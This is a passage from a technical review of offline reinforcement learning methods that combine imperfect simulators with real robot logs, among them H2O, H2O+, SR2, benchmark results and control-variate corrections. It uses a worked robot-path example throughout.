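Niu and colleagues used the same robot, log and fault to test the effect of log size. They kept the simulator's buffer at a million transitions throughout and averaged three runs. H2O could do worse than CQL with 40,000 or fewer real transitions, which amounts to at most 40 HalfCheetah episodes of 1,000 steps each.

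This is a problem for the method because engineers with small logs have the most to gain from a simulator. Better gap estimates might help H2O work with smaller logs, but only if the drop comes from poor estimates rather than a lack of real experience. An experimenter could test this by training the classifiers on all 100,000 transitions and the Q-function and policy on only 40,000.

### B4MRL: stronger rivals and more kinds of error

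An independent test two years later was less favourable. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) introduced B4MRL, a set of tasks that pair logs with faulty simulators. The faults include wrong physics, missing or noisy observations, and noisy actions. In some tasks the log itself is misleading.

Linial and colleagues compared H2O with two algorithms that used only the simulator and three that used only the log. They kept each algorithm's published settings, arguing that an engineer wouldn't know the simulator's errors in advance and so couldn't tune for them. Of the log-only algorithms, TD3-BC keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones, and MOPO learns a model of the physics from the log and trains the policy on short runs inside that model.

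Linial and colleagues also built a second hybrid method, HyMOPO, which trains several residual models on the log to correct the simulator's next states. The policy then practises in the corrected simulator, in five-step runs that start from logged states. If the simulator is useless, learning the correction should be about as hard as learning the physics from scratch, so the method loses little. HyMOPO inherits MOPO's penalty on uncertain predictions, but they set its strength to zero. Unlike H2O, HyMOPO needs a simulator that can start from any logged state.

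These are the HalfCheetah scores with wrong physics, averaged over three runs. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Log | Fault | Best with simulator alone | Best with log alone | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gravity | 35.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Medium | Gravity | 35.3 | 66.1 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Medium-replay | Gravity | 35.3 | 67.8 | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Medium-expert | Gravity | 35.3 | 94.3 | 41.2 | 95.1 |
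| Random | Friction | 65.9 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| Medium | Friction | 65.9 | 66.1 | 55.7 | 73.9 |
| Medium-replay | Friction | 65.9 | 67.8 | 49.8 | 68.6 |
| Medium-expert | Friction | 65.9 | 94.3 | 18.9 | 99.2 |

H2O beat the best single-source result in one of eight cases, by half a point. HyMOPO beat it in five, though often narrowly. This comparison favors the single-source methods because it picks the best of several algorithms after the fact. Compared with only SAC and TD3-BC, H2O beat both on the random, medium and medium-replay logs with doubled gravity, which agrees with the 2022 results.

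The other 2022 results are less convincing, because the single-source baselines here are much stronger. TD3-BC rose from 48.3 on the medium log to 84.3 on the medium-expert log, whereas CQL's return dropped between those logs in 2022. So H2O probably beat the log alone on medium-expert data because the baseline was weak. The friction results look doubtful for a similar reason. In 2022, SAC did worse with altered friction than with doubled gravity, and its return of 2,684 ± 2,646 suggests that some runs learned well and others hardly at all. In Linial and colleagues' runs, friction was the milder fault and SAC scored 65.9. That score equals a return of about 7,900 by D4RL's reference returns, which is higher than H2O's return with altered friction on any log in 2022.

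Milder simulator faults also favour training in the simulator alone. With action noise of 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 1, SAC scored 82.4 and 62.7 respectively, and H2O scored lower on all four logs at both levels. When one minor variable was hidden from the simulator's observations, SAC scored 83.3, while the hybrids H2O and HyMOPO scored 58.9 and 76.1 on the medium log. To always do at least as well as the better source, a method would need to recognise when the simulator is good enough to use as it is.

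### When the log itself misleads

H2O and similar methods treat the log as the truth about the real system. This can fail even when every transition is recorded accurately, if whoever chose the actions used information that the log omits and that also affects the outcome. This problem is called hidden confounding. For example, a driver may act on eye contact with another driver, or a doctor on a patient's appearance.

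Linial and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two actions, A and B, in a situation that takes one of two forms:

| | Form 1 (one third of cases) | Form 2 (two thirds) | True average | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/18 (28%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Action B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 (42%) | 1/4 (25%) |

B is better in both forms. But the person who made the log could see the form, and always chose B in form 1, which is harder, and A in form 2, so A looks better in the log. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the log's success rates are already exact for the cases it contains.

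Confounding can also hide a simulator's errors. Suppose the real shortcut at the fork succeeds 90% of the time when it is dry and 10% when it is wet, and it is dry a quarter of the time, so the average is still 30%. If an operator who could see the ground took the shortcut only when it was dry, and nobody recorded the weather, the log would show 90% success, the same as the faulty simulator. The dynamics ratio would be 1 and the estimated gap would be 0, so a policy that can't see the weather would take the shortcut and earn 3. A correct simulator, with 30% success, would look wrong, and exact reweighting would raise the shortcut's value from 3 to 9.

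Linial and colleagues confounded the HalfCheetah logs by blanking one variable or adding noise to all the variables, after the original agent had acted on the true values. The simulator had doubled gravity. On the medium-expert log with a weak confounder, H2O scored 34.3, TD3-BC scored 91.4 from the log alone, and HyMOPO scored 99.3. H2O scored only 41.2 on the same log without a confounder, so the confounder isn't the main reason for its poor result.

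Stronger distortions hurt both hybrids. These are the scores on the medium log:

| Medium log | SAC, simulator alone | TD3-BC, log alone | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 35.1 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Vertical velocity blanked | 35.1 | 46.1 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Heavier noise added | 35.1 | 41.0 | 17.3 | 9.8 |

With the heavier noise, both hybrids did much worse than training on either source alone. HyMOPO lost 63 points, while TD3-BC lost 7. This is perhaps because HyMOPO starts the simulator from the logged states, so errors in those states affect both the correction and the practice runs.

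Linial and colleagues attribute these losses to confounding, but their own control experiment gives reason to doubt that. They also collected logs from an agent that never saw the blanked variable, so those logs include everything the agent used. With vertical velocity blanked, H2O scored 14.1 and HyMOPO 37.1 on such a log, no better overall than on the confounded one. Different agents produced the two logs, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, missing information seems to cause much of the loss even without confounding.

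H2O has a further problem in these tests if the simulator still outputs the variable that is blank in the log. The classifiers could then distinguish the two sources by that variable alone, and their estimates would carry little information about the physics.

### ODRL: very small logs

In the 2024 benchmark *ODRL*, the unmodified task serves as the simulator and the altered one as the real world, the reverse of the usual setup. For the setting with a live simulator and a fixed real log, Lyu and colleagues provided only 5,000 logged transitions for each walking task. They argue that existing offline algorithms can learn good policies from a large log alone, in which case the simulator would add nothing. But H2O could already fall behind CQL with a log eight times that size, so this is a hard test for any method that uses the log to estimate the gap between simulator and reality.

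The main comparison used a four-legged robot whose ankles could turn only 8 degrees instead of 40, and a two-legged walker with shortened legs. Each method took 500,000 steps in the simulator and had a log from a random, medium or expert policy. The baselines combined SAC on simulated transitions with a standard offline safeguard, such as CQL's penalty, on logged ones, without estimating any gap between the two sources.

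Simply mixing logged and simulated data was often competitive with methods that estimate the gap between simulator and reality, and sometimes beat them. No method did well with random logs, but expert logs didn't reliably improve results. In mazes, where the walls differed between simulator and reality, most methods scored zero.

Almost every method did well on the robot with restricted ankles, although this was the most severe version of that fault. If policies from the intact simulator already work on the damaged robot uncorrected, estimating the gap between the two can't help much. A fault seems to matter more when good policies rely on the affected part, and counting altered parameters doesn't measure that reliance.

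Lyu and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, mainly from experiments in a different setting, where each method could also take 100,000 live steps in the target. In that setting too, SAC trained on both sources without any correction did well on many faults. Reweighting simulated data often did worse than DARC's reward penalty. This seems to contradict H2O's ablation, but both results can be right, because this version of reweighting trained its Q-function only on simulated transitions, while H2O also trains on the log.

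They also compared simulator and target scores on two tasks. VGDF, which selects simulated transitions by the value of their next states, scored poorly in the simulator but well in the target. DARC and plain reweighting did fairly well in the simulator but usually did poorly in the target. Most other methods did well in both. Two tasks are too few to measure a correlation, but they show that an engineer can't safely choose a method or a penalty strength by its score in the simulator.

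### Newer results

Results from 2026 on *ODRL* tasks use two fixed datasets, so they don't update the comparison with a live simulator. Xia and colleagues tested seven methods on 32 tasks, which combine four robots with gravity or friction at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the normal value. Each task provided a million transitions from the source and 5,000 from the target.

| Method | Use of source data | Total score, 32 tasks |
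|---|---|---|
| BOSA | Keeps transitions that a learned model of the target finds plausible | 826 |
| DARA | Subtracts the estimated gap from the reward | 887 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Plain mixing | 895 |
| IGDF | Filters by a learned measure of similarity | 917 |
| OTDF | Filters by matching to individual target transitions | 1,007 |
| DmC | Generates extra transitions that resemble the target's | 1,045 |
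| LoDADA | Filters by the estimated gap in each region | 1,207 |

DARA's gap penalty made no overall difference. It scored higher than plain mixing on 16 tasks, lower on 15 and the same on one.

The best newer methods beat plain mixing. LoDADA, Xia and colleagues' own method, had the top score on 18 tasks. Two tasks account for about a third of its 312-point advantage over plain mixing. On one of them, HalfCheetah with five times normal gravity, LoDADA scored 71.1 and plain mixing scored 20.9.

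Every method in this comparison uses both datasets, so the scores rank ways of combining them but don't measure how much the source data added. Measuring that would require a comparison with a policy trained on the 5,000 target transitions alone.

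## Can simulated experience be corrected without a value penalty?

In H2O's ablation, reweighting mattered far more than the gap penalty. Niu and colleagues dropped the penalty in H2O+, released in 2023 and published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025.

Niu and colleagues mainly object that H2O inherits CQL's excessive caution. A policy chooses undervalued actions less often, so it explores less of the simulator, even though exploration was the reason for having one. They also argue that the policy has to "unlearn" these low values, a point they take from work on policies that train first on a log and then online. H2O trains on both at once and never switches its penalty off, so new simulated experience can't fully correct the low values. Their other objections are that H2O's gap estimate takes a lot of computation and is prone to error, and that its design can't use newer offline algorithms.

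The evidence that the penalty does harm is weak. With reweighting, H2O scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it. In simulated practice for two robot tasks, H2O's data clustered in a narrower high-value area than H2O+'s, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not be the cause.

### An anchor learned from the log

H2O+ trains a separate function V(s), the value of a state, using only states and actions from the real log. It borrows the training error from implicit Q-learning (IQL):

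|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the logged actions. A larger τ gives more weight to the higher Q-values. If the robot's log contains 20% shortcuts, with a true value of 3, and 80% detours, with a true value of 7.6, then V at the fork is 6.68 for τ = 0.5, 7.16 for τ = 0.7 and 7.48 for τ = 0.9. V never uses the value of an action missing from the log, so it avoids the usual extrapolation errors without a penalty.

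V then serves as an anchor in the Bellman target, for logged and simulated transitions alike:

Q(s, a) → r + γ × [λ × V(s′) + (1 − λ) × (average Q(s′, a′) over the policy's actions + entropy bonus)]

This is soft actor-critic's ordinary target when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 the value of s′ comes from the better logged actions instead of the policy's next action. Niu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 throughout. They suggest a larger λ for more reliable simulators, which seems backwards, since a larger λ means relying more on the log.

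H2O+ still weights simulated Bellman errors by H2O's dynamics ratio. It needs this weight because the anchor doesn't correct the simulated next state. At the fork, the episode ends after one decision, so the anchor has no effect and only the ratio can lower the shortcut's value.

In long tasks, even a small λ has a large effect. Suppose wrong physics adds an error of 1 to the target at every step. With γ = 0.99, the error under ordinary updates grows to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With λ = 0.1 and a correct V, only 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 of the next state's error carries over, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.

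The anchor also lowers the value estimates of a policy that outperforms the log. If the policy earns 7 per step and the logged behaviour earns 5, their true values are 700 and 500, but the mixed estimate for the policy settles at about 518. H2O+ is therefore also conservative, to a degree that depends on the quality of the log instead of the estimated gap. Both calculations treat V as fixed, but the published equations fit V to the same Q-function that trains on simulated data, so some of the simulator's errors can still reach V.

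### What H2O+ gained

Niu and colleagues tested nine simulator faults on HalfCheetah and seven on the two-legged walker, including resized thighs, restricted joints and a torso four times as long. The table shows returns averaged over all faults, with five runs per fault.

| Task and log | SAC, simulator alone | CQL, log alone | IQL, log alone | DARC | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,594 | 5,774 | 5,207 | 5,863 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
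| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,594 | 6,066 | 5,605 | 6,054 | 6,896 | 7,187 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 1,865 | 3,261 | 3,390 | 1,624 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

The walker results are the strongest evidence for the milder method. H2O did worse there than either algorithm that used only the log, while H2O+ did slightly better than both. DARC still won by a wide margin on some faults that did little damage. With soft feet and the medium-replay log, for example, its return was 9,058, compared with 7,068 for H2O+.

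An ablation on HalfCheetah, with the medium-replay log and doubled gravity, separates the anchor from the ratio:

| λ | Dynamics ratio | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 6,738 ± 444 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 6,861 ± 268 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 6,677 ± 252 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 6,563 ± 752 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,242 ± 68 |
| 0.1 | No | 5,579 ± 530 |

The full H2O scored 6,813. Removing the ratio lowered the score by 1,282 points, to below the 5,774 that CQL reached using only the log. Removing the anchor lowered it by 123 points, well within the variation between runs. The version with λ = 0 has neither an anchor nor a penalty, yet it scored within 75 points of the full H2O. On this task, reweighting accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Niu and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation on the walker, where H2O+ had its largest lead over H2O and the anchor may matter more.

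### Do penalties matter more when the gap is large?

H2O+ loses its lead in some of the hardest tests. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, it beat H2O by 319 points at 1.25 times normal gravity, 465 at 1.5 times and 48 at twice normal gravity. Niu and colleagues wrote that H2O+ won at every level, but their own figures show that it returned 6,135 at three times normal gravity, while H2O returned 6,171. With the quadrupled torso and the medium log, H2O+ returned 5,484, compared with 6,327 for H2O and 6,066 for CQL without a simulator.

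The results only partly support using a penalty when the simulator is badly wrong. The difference at tripled gravity is negligible, with standard deviations of 811 and 1,209. The torso result is also uncertain, because H2O+'s runs varied by 1,382. With the same torso and the medium-replay log, H2O+ scored higher, 6,718 to 6,225, and those runs varied much less.

The walker results suggest the opposite. A policy trained only in the simulator returned 894 when the simulated thigh was half its real size and 1,151 when it was double, so both simulators were poor. H2O+ beat H2O by 1,465 points with the half-size thigh and by 1,188 with the double-size one.

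H2O's penalty has a fixed total, so there is also little reason to expect it to help more as the gap widens. DARC's reward penalty does grow with the gap, up to its cap, but its returns with the long torso were only 45 and 724. DARC doesn't train its policy on the log, so it had no better data to learn from once the simulator became useless.

### Restarting the simulator from logged states

*State Revisit and Re-explore* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps H2O's penalty and ratio but changes where simulated episodes begin. Its method, SR2, addresses errors that accumulate over an episode. If each simulated step has a 90% chance of staying on the path the real robot would follow, the chance of still being on that path after 50 steps is about 0.5%. If the simulator starts from the state the real robot reached at step 45, the chance of still being on that path at step 50 is 59%.

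SR2 sorts the logged states and actions by reward and picks one at random. A small network, the meta-policy, decides whether to reset the simulator to that state or use the normal starting position. Its reward depends on how much the main policy's Q-value changes there, which favours states where the main policy is still learning. H2O then trains on the results as usual. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024) had also used logged states to guide the use of an inaccurate simulator, by fitting a generative network to the distribution of those states.

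The averages below cover only the faults on which Chen and colleagues tested SR2. Their published averages for H2O and H2O+ also include other faults.

| Task and log | Faults | H2O | H2O+ | SR2, 1 million steps | SR2, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 6 | 6,495 | 6,836 | 7,049 | 7,224 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 6 | 6,850 | 7,006 | 7,314 | 7,640 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 6 | 5,428 | – | 5,422 | 7,822 |
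| Walker, medium-replay | 5 | 2,801 | 3,468 | 4,264 | 4,368 |

With equal training, SR2 helped most on the walker and made no difference on medium-expert data. Its large gain on that data came only after three million steps, and no other method was trained that long.

Most of the benefit comes from restarting at all, not from choosing when to restart. On one HalfCheetah task, H2O's return was 5,928. Random restarts raised it to 7,098, and the meta-policy raised it further to 7,315, but this last gain is within the noise. The pattern was similar on a second task, where the returns were 7,212, 7,495 and 7,614, respectively.

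Chen and colleagues also argue that the number of samples H2O needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while the number SR2 needs grows only polynomially. The argument depends on their claim, made without a detailed derivation, that SR2 visits more of the states the best policy would reach. It also covers only which states are visited in the simulator. The first step after a restart uses the same wrong physics, so a policy trained in a badly wrong simulator still learns wrong outcomes unless H2O's ratio and penalty correct them.

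SR2 still outperformed H2O with the quadrupled torso. After a million steps, it returned 6,806 on the medium log and 3,894 on the medium-expert log, compared with 6,327 and 3,307 for H2O. This is probably because restarts keep practice near logged states, where the classifiers have real data. On the medium-expert log, H2O's transition classifier classified more of SR2's data than of H2O's as probably real, though at most about a tenth of either. But that classifier's output also depends on the robot's state, so restarts would raise this share even if every simulated outcome were wrong.

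Chen and colleagues also tested the policies on a real 8 kg robot that balances on two wheels. SR2's policy kept the robot balanced throughout the test, while H2O's became unstable after about 15 seconds.

### Weighting by Bellman targets

The target-aligned Bellman backup of Liu and Long replaces the gap penalty with a weight based on value. It works with two fixed logs, a large one from the simulator and a small one from the real system. A model predicts the real reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ for each simulated action, and a value function V, trained only on real data, scores both outcomes:

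mismatch = |(r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′))|

The weight on the simulated transition is proportional to exp(−mismatch), and the weights in each batch add up to 1.

At the fork, the model would predict a value of 3 for the shortcut. A simulated success, worth 10, has a mismatch of 7 and a weight proportional to 0.0009, while a fall has a mismatch of 3 and a weight proportional to 0.05. With this weighting, the simulated data give the shortcut a value of about 1.4 and the detour almost 8, so the policy would take the detour. Both values are wrong because the method, like PAR, treats ordinary chance as error.

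The weights also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were a tenth as large, the same data would give the shortcut a value of 8.6 and the detour 7.8 in the original units, so the shortcut would rank higher. The published settings include a temperature of 0.3 that may rescale the mismatch, but the temperature doesn't appear in the formula for the weights.

The main protection against a bad simulator may instead come from training the policy only on real transitions. The policy learns to copy logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher Q-values. Simulated data can affect which logged actions it copies, but can't directly teach it new ones. If the log held only shortcuts, the policy wouldn't learn the detour, even if the simulator modeled it perfectly.

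Liu and Long's ablation supports this reading:

| Task | Plain mixing | Weights, policy trained on both logs | Weights, policy trained on real log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, altered body | 38.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted joint | 12.3 | 9.3 | 41.7 |
| Walker, altered body | 23.0 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Hopper, restricted joints | 58.7 | 23.4 | 64.6 |

When the policy also trained on simulated actions, the weights gave little or no improvement over plain mixing, and on the hopper the score fell by more than half. A version that dropped the weights but still trained the policy only on the real log would show how much the weights contribute, but Liu and Long didn't report one. They also left out a baseline that used only the 5,000 real transitions, so it's unclear how much the simulated data helped.

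The estimated mismatch does seem to track the true difference in Bellman target. Liu and Long computed that difference for 10,000 simulated actions by replaying them in the target environment. It rose with the estimated mismatch on both tasks they tried, but not consistently with a distance between transitions. They also proved that the true difference is at most the estimated mismatch plus (1 + γL)ε, where ε is the model's prediction error and L limits how steeply V can change. With only 5,000 real transitions, ε may be large in much of the state space.

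The weights on simulated data add up to 1 in each batch, so these data keep the same total weight in training the Q-function even if the simulator is wrong everywhere. Training the policy only on real transitions limits the harm but can't make up for a poor real log. On the hopper with altered friction, the method scored 8.2, while plain mixing scored 7.9.

### Simulated data as a control variate

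Hemo and colleagues use simulated data only to reduce the random error in estimates from real data, through a standard statistical technique called control variates. To estimate the average of a quantity X, one subtracts λ × (Y − average of Y) from X, where Y is a related quantity whose average is already known. The subtracted term is zero on average, so it can't introduce bias, however poorly Y approximates X.

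Suppose half of all attempts at the shortcut start from an easy position and half from a hard one. The real values are 5 and 1, which average 3. The simulator gives 10 and 8, which average 9. By chance, the log contains seven easy starts and three hard ones, so its average is 3.8, leaving aside luck in individual attempts. Simulating the same ten starts gives an average of 9.4, which is 0.4 above the simulator's long-run average. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4, and with λ = 2 it is 3, the real average. The simulator's average error of 6 cancels because it affects both simulated averages.

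Hemo and colleagues apply this to the Bellman error:

average over the log of (real error² − λ × simulated error²) + λ × average over simulated data of (w × simulated error²)

The simulated errors in the first average come from replaying the logged actions in the simulator, as described earlier. The weight w corrects for differences in how often the logs and the simulator visit each state and action. It doesn't involve the next state, so it avoids the infinite ratios that deterministic physics can cause. If w is exact, the two simulated terms cancel on average for every λ, so training depends only on the real error.

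The simulator's physics can therefore affect the variance of the updates but not their average. The proof bounds the part of the variance that comes from which states and actions are in the log. That part is at most 2(1 − λ)² times its original size, plus a term proportional to λ² and to the squared difference between real and simulated next-state values. Simulated outcomes are independent of real ones, so they can't reduce the variance that comes from randomness in the real outcomes. In practice, the method estimates w with a classifier, drops simulated corrections where w exceeds 3, and keeps the total loss from falling below zero. The proof doesn't cover the estimated weights or the limit on the loss.

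The method sets λ from the correlation between real and simulated errors, so the simulator has less influence as it becomes less accurate. In tests with live real experience on a four-legged robot, λ averaged 0.37 for a small gap between simulation and reality, 0.21 for a medium one and 0.08 for a large one. On the walker, it fell from 0.45 to 0.25. In a separate test with increasing gaps, plain mixing eventually did worse than real data alone, while the control variate did about as well as real data alone. PAR's reward penalty performed much like plain mixing, which Hemo and colleagues attribute to the penalty leaving biased Bellman targets in place.

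Plain mixing can still be better when real data are very scarce. In a test of value estimates for a simulated humanoid, plain mixing had the lowest error with the smallest real dataset, and the control variate became more accurate at roughly 2,000 real samples.

For fixed datasets, Hemo and colleagues applied CQL's penalty to the real and simulated data separately, which removes the gap penalty but still penalizes unfamiliar actions in general. This version outperformed both plain mixing and real data alone on a hopper, with 2,000 real and 100,000 simulated transitions, and on a task where a robotic arm strikes a puck. The puck simulator was only slightly wrong, with damping of 0.24 instead of 0.2. Both tests also required knowing the policy that had recorded the log, because the same policy had to collect the simulated data. Logs from human drivers or operators wouldn't meet this condition.

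A method that falls back on real data may lose nothing by ignoring the simulator if the simulator's errors are unknown. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined live experience in a target environment with fixed data from one whose dynamics had shifted. They showed that, without information about the shift, the fixed data don't in general reduce the number of target samples needed, even if the shift is subtle. The control variate gets its information by comparing real and simulated outcomes for logged actions. It can't do this for actions outside the log, which are the ones a simulator could otherwise add.

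## What protects the policy where there are no real data to check the simulator?

Gap penalties depend on real data that contradict the simulator. There are no such data in an unchecked region, such as the shortcut when the robot's log contains only detours.

A better gap measure can't fix this. Suppose the real shortcut succeeds either 90% of the time, as in the simulator, or 30% of the time. In both cases the log contains only detours and the simulated data are the same, so an algorithm that learns only from these two sources has to treat the cases alike. It can either lower the shortcut's value without evidence against the shortcut or leave the value at 9. Which of these H2O does depends on what its classifiers output for states and actions that appear only in simulation.

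### What the classifiers learn in an empty region

H2O's transition classifier adds the output of its own network to the visit classifier's score:

log-odds of "real" = v(s, a) + t(s, a, s′)

The term v comes from the visit classifier, and t is the estimated logarithm of the dynamics ratio. During training, each simulated transition pushes t down with a strength equal to the current probability of "real", and each logged transition pushes t up with a strength equal to the current probability of "simulated". Where both kinds of data exist, the pushes balance when t equals the logarithm of the true ratio.

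If the log has no shortcuts, the visit classifier learns to output "simulated" from the state and action alone. Once it gives "real" a probability of 1 in 10,000, each simulated attempt pushes t with a strength of only about 0.0001, compared with about 0.5 if the two sources supplied equal amounts of data. Because the classification is already correct without the next state, training makes little use of the next state. H2O's published settings suggest that it squashes the visit classifier's outputs too, which would keep the probability of "real" above about 1.8% and leave a somewhat stronger push.

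Any remaining training signal favors "simulated", and there are no logged attempts to counter it. The final value of t therefore depends on how quickly each network learned, how long training lasted and what the transition network learned in other regions. The estimated gap could end up near zero or near its cap of 4. Neither value would be evidence of how often the shortcut works in reality, because the training data are the same whether its real success rate is 90% or 30%.

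Niu and colleagues write that H2O will generally underestimate values outside the log. This requires the penalty on unlogged actions, βω/d_sim, to be positive, which in turn requires a positive estimated gap. H2O keeps the gap positive by setting a lower limit of 10⁻⁴⁵, but that limit is far too small to change a value.

At the fork, suppose 60% of simulated attempts take the shortcut and the log contains only detours:

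| Shortcut's share of the estimated gap | β | Weight on simulated shortcuts | Shortcut | Detour | Policy takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 9 | 7.6 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 8.98 | 7.61 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1/55 | 8.08 | 7.61 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.33 | 8.31 | Detour |

If the estimated gap on the shortcut is near zero, the shortcut keeps its value of 9. If the classifiers assign the whole gap to the shortcut, the policy still takes it with β = 0.01, the setting in Niu and colleagues' simulated experiments, but takes the detour with β = 1. The detour is the wrong choice if the simulator is right about the shortcut.

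### Tests of the argument

One could test this directly by deleting one region's data from a log, training the classifiers, and comparing the gaps they estimate in that region for a correct simulator and a faulty one. Niu and colleagues' experiments don't include such a test, so the argument is based on H2O's design.

The closest evidence comes from *DmC* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained DARA's classifiers on data from a simulated four-legged robot, with many source transitions and few target ones. The classifiers gave every source transition almost the same probability of being from the target, and the resulting reward penalties were near zero. Van and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to the imbalance between the datasets. Their target data were scarce overall, not missing from one region, so this isn't quite the same problem, but it shows that having too little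 target data can leave almost no penalty. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that methods based on domain classifiers need a lot of target data.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, showed a related failure outside reinforcement learning: a classifier can separate two datasets almost perfectly and still badly estimate the ratio of their probability densities. In one test, they compared two bell curves with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. Their model had the correct form and only one adjustable parameter, yet its estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

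In their experiments, the problem appeared when the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20. The shortcut's dynamics gap is only 0.79, but it measures differences in outcomes alone. A transition classifier also compares the states and actions in the two datasets, which can differ much more when a policy explores far from the log.

When the density ratio between two datasets is hard to estimate, Rhodes and colleagues make it easier by creating a chain of intermediate datasets, each a blend of the two originals, and multiplying the ratios between neighbours. But a blend of logged detours and simulated shortcuts still contains no information about how real shortcuts end.

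*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) found similar errors with two bell curves that barely overlap. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) lists the same weakness in its newer estimator and recommends plotting the estimated log ratios, which become extreme when the distributions barely overlap. H2O limits its classifiers' outputs, which could hide this warning sign.

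### The costs of caution and trust

The visit classifier does contain useful information about unchecked regions, since a confident "simulated" output indicates that the log has little or no data there. H2O cancels this output when it computes the gap. Other methods, including that of Xia and colleagues, in effect treat a lack of nearby real data as a reason for doubt. Van and colleagues score each simulated transition by comparing two distances:

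score = ln(distance to the k-th nearest real transition) − ln(distance to the k-th nearest simulated transition)

A transition with a high score gets less weight. Calculating the score doesn't require a neural network, so there is no network to overfit. However, the score rises both when the simulator's next state is wrong and when the log has no similar transitions. If the log contained only detours, the shortcut would get less weight even if the simulator were right about it.

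If the log instead contained only shortcuts, the same rule would penalise the detour, even though the simulator models it perfectly. A strong enough penalty would keep the robot on the shortcut, where it earns 3 instead of 7.6. A simulator is most useful for actions missing from the log, and penalising all of them gives up that benefit.

With a log of detours, the choice looks like this:

| | Real success rate 90% | Real success rate 30% |
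|---|---|---|
| Return from the shortcut | 9 | 3 |
| Return from the detour | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Better choice | Shortcut, by 1.4 | Detour, by 4.6 |

Let p be the probability that the simulator is right about the shortcut. The shortcut has the higher expected return if 9p + 3(1 − p) > 7.6, which means p must be above 4.6/6, or about 77%. If every fall also cost 10 in repairs, the threshold would be 92.5%.

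The log and the simulator don't determine p. The simulator's accuracy on the detour may raise p a little, but only if errors on the two routes tend to occur together. Any protection for the policy has to come from an extra assumption or new information.

### A known limit on the simulator's error

An upper bound on the simulator's error can be enough to choose an action. If the simulator's success rates are never wrong by more than 10 percentage points, the shortcut is worth at least 8 and the robot should take it. With a bound of 20 points, the shortcut could be worth as little as 7, so the bound doesn't settle the choice.

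Assuming that the error changes smoothly could give such a bound. Suppose the log contains attempts on a path five metres from the shortcut, the simulator is off by 2 points on that path, and the error changes by at most 1 point per metre. Then the simulator is off by at most 7 points on the shortcut. But friction changes abruptly at the edge of an oil patch, so the error could too, and data from the dry side wouldn't show this.

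Robust optimisation trains a policy to do well under the worst of a set of possible dynamics. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) applies this to offline learning as an alternative to penalising unfamiliar actions. If the set includes a 30% success rate for the shortcut, the policy takes the detour, however unlikely that rate is. Xia and colleagues object that these sets must be carefully specified, may leave out the true dynamics and tend to make policies too conservative.

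Qu and colleagues combine data from the wrong dynamics with live real samples, and show that in the worst case the wrong-dynamics data barely help. Getting within ε of the best return still takes on the order of H³SA/ε² real samples, the same order as without those data, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This holds even with a known limit on how much the two dynamics differ for any state and action.

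Very small differences are enough for this result. With 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.01, the limit can be as low as 0.12 percentage points. Differences that small are hard to detect but can still change which policy is within ε of the best. A bound of 10 points is enough to decide the choice at the fork only because the simulated values there differ by much more than the accuracy Qu and colleagues consider.

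Their positive result assumes a minimum difference instead. For each state and action, the two dynamics must either match exactly or differ by at least a known amount m. The algorithm must also be able to reach every state and action in the real environment with probability at least σ. It first explores to find where the dynamics differ, then collects more real data there and reuses the old data everywhere else. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs this many real samples:

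H³ × (number of state-action pairs that differ)/ε² + H²S²A/(σm)²

If 12 of 64 pairs differ, the first term is about 80% smaller than the number of samples needed to learn from scratch. The second term is the number of samples needed to find those pairs, which doesn't grow as ε gets smaller. If finding them would take too many samples, the algorithm doesn't use the old data.

Qu and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with 16 states, where the target had three states that the agent could never leave. Their algorithm learned the best policy from about a million target samples, while a standard online algorithm learned more slowly. Their algorithm still did better when they set m to 0.45 and its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4.

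In the robot example, if we knew that m is 0.6, we would know that the real shortcut succeeds either 90% of the time or at most 30% of the time. The algorithm would find out which by trying the shortcut, but that isn't possible with a fixed log.

### Penalties on model uncertainty

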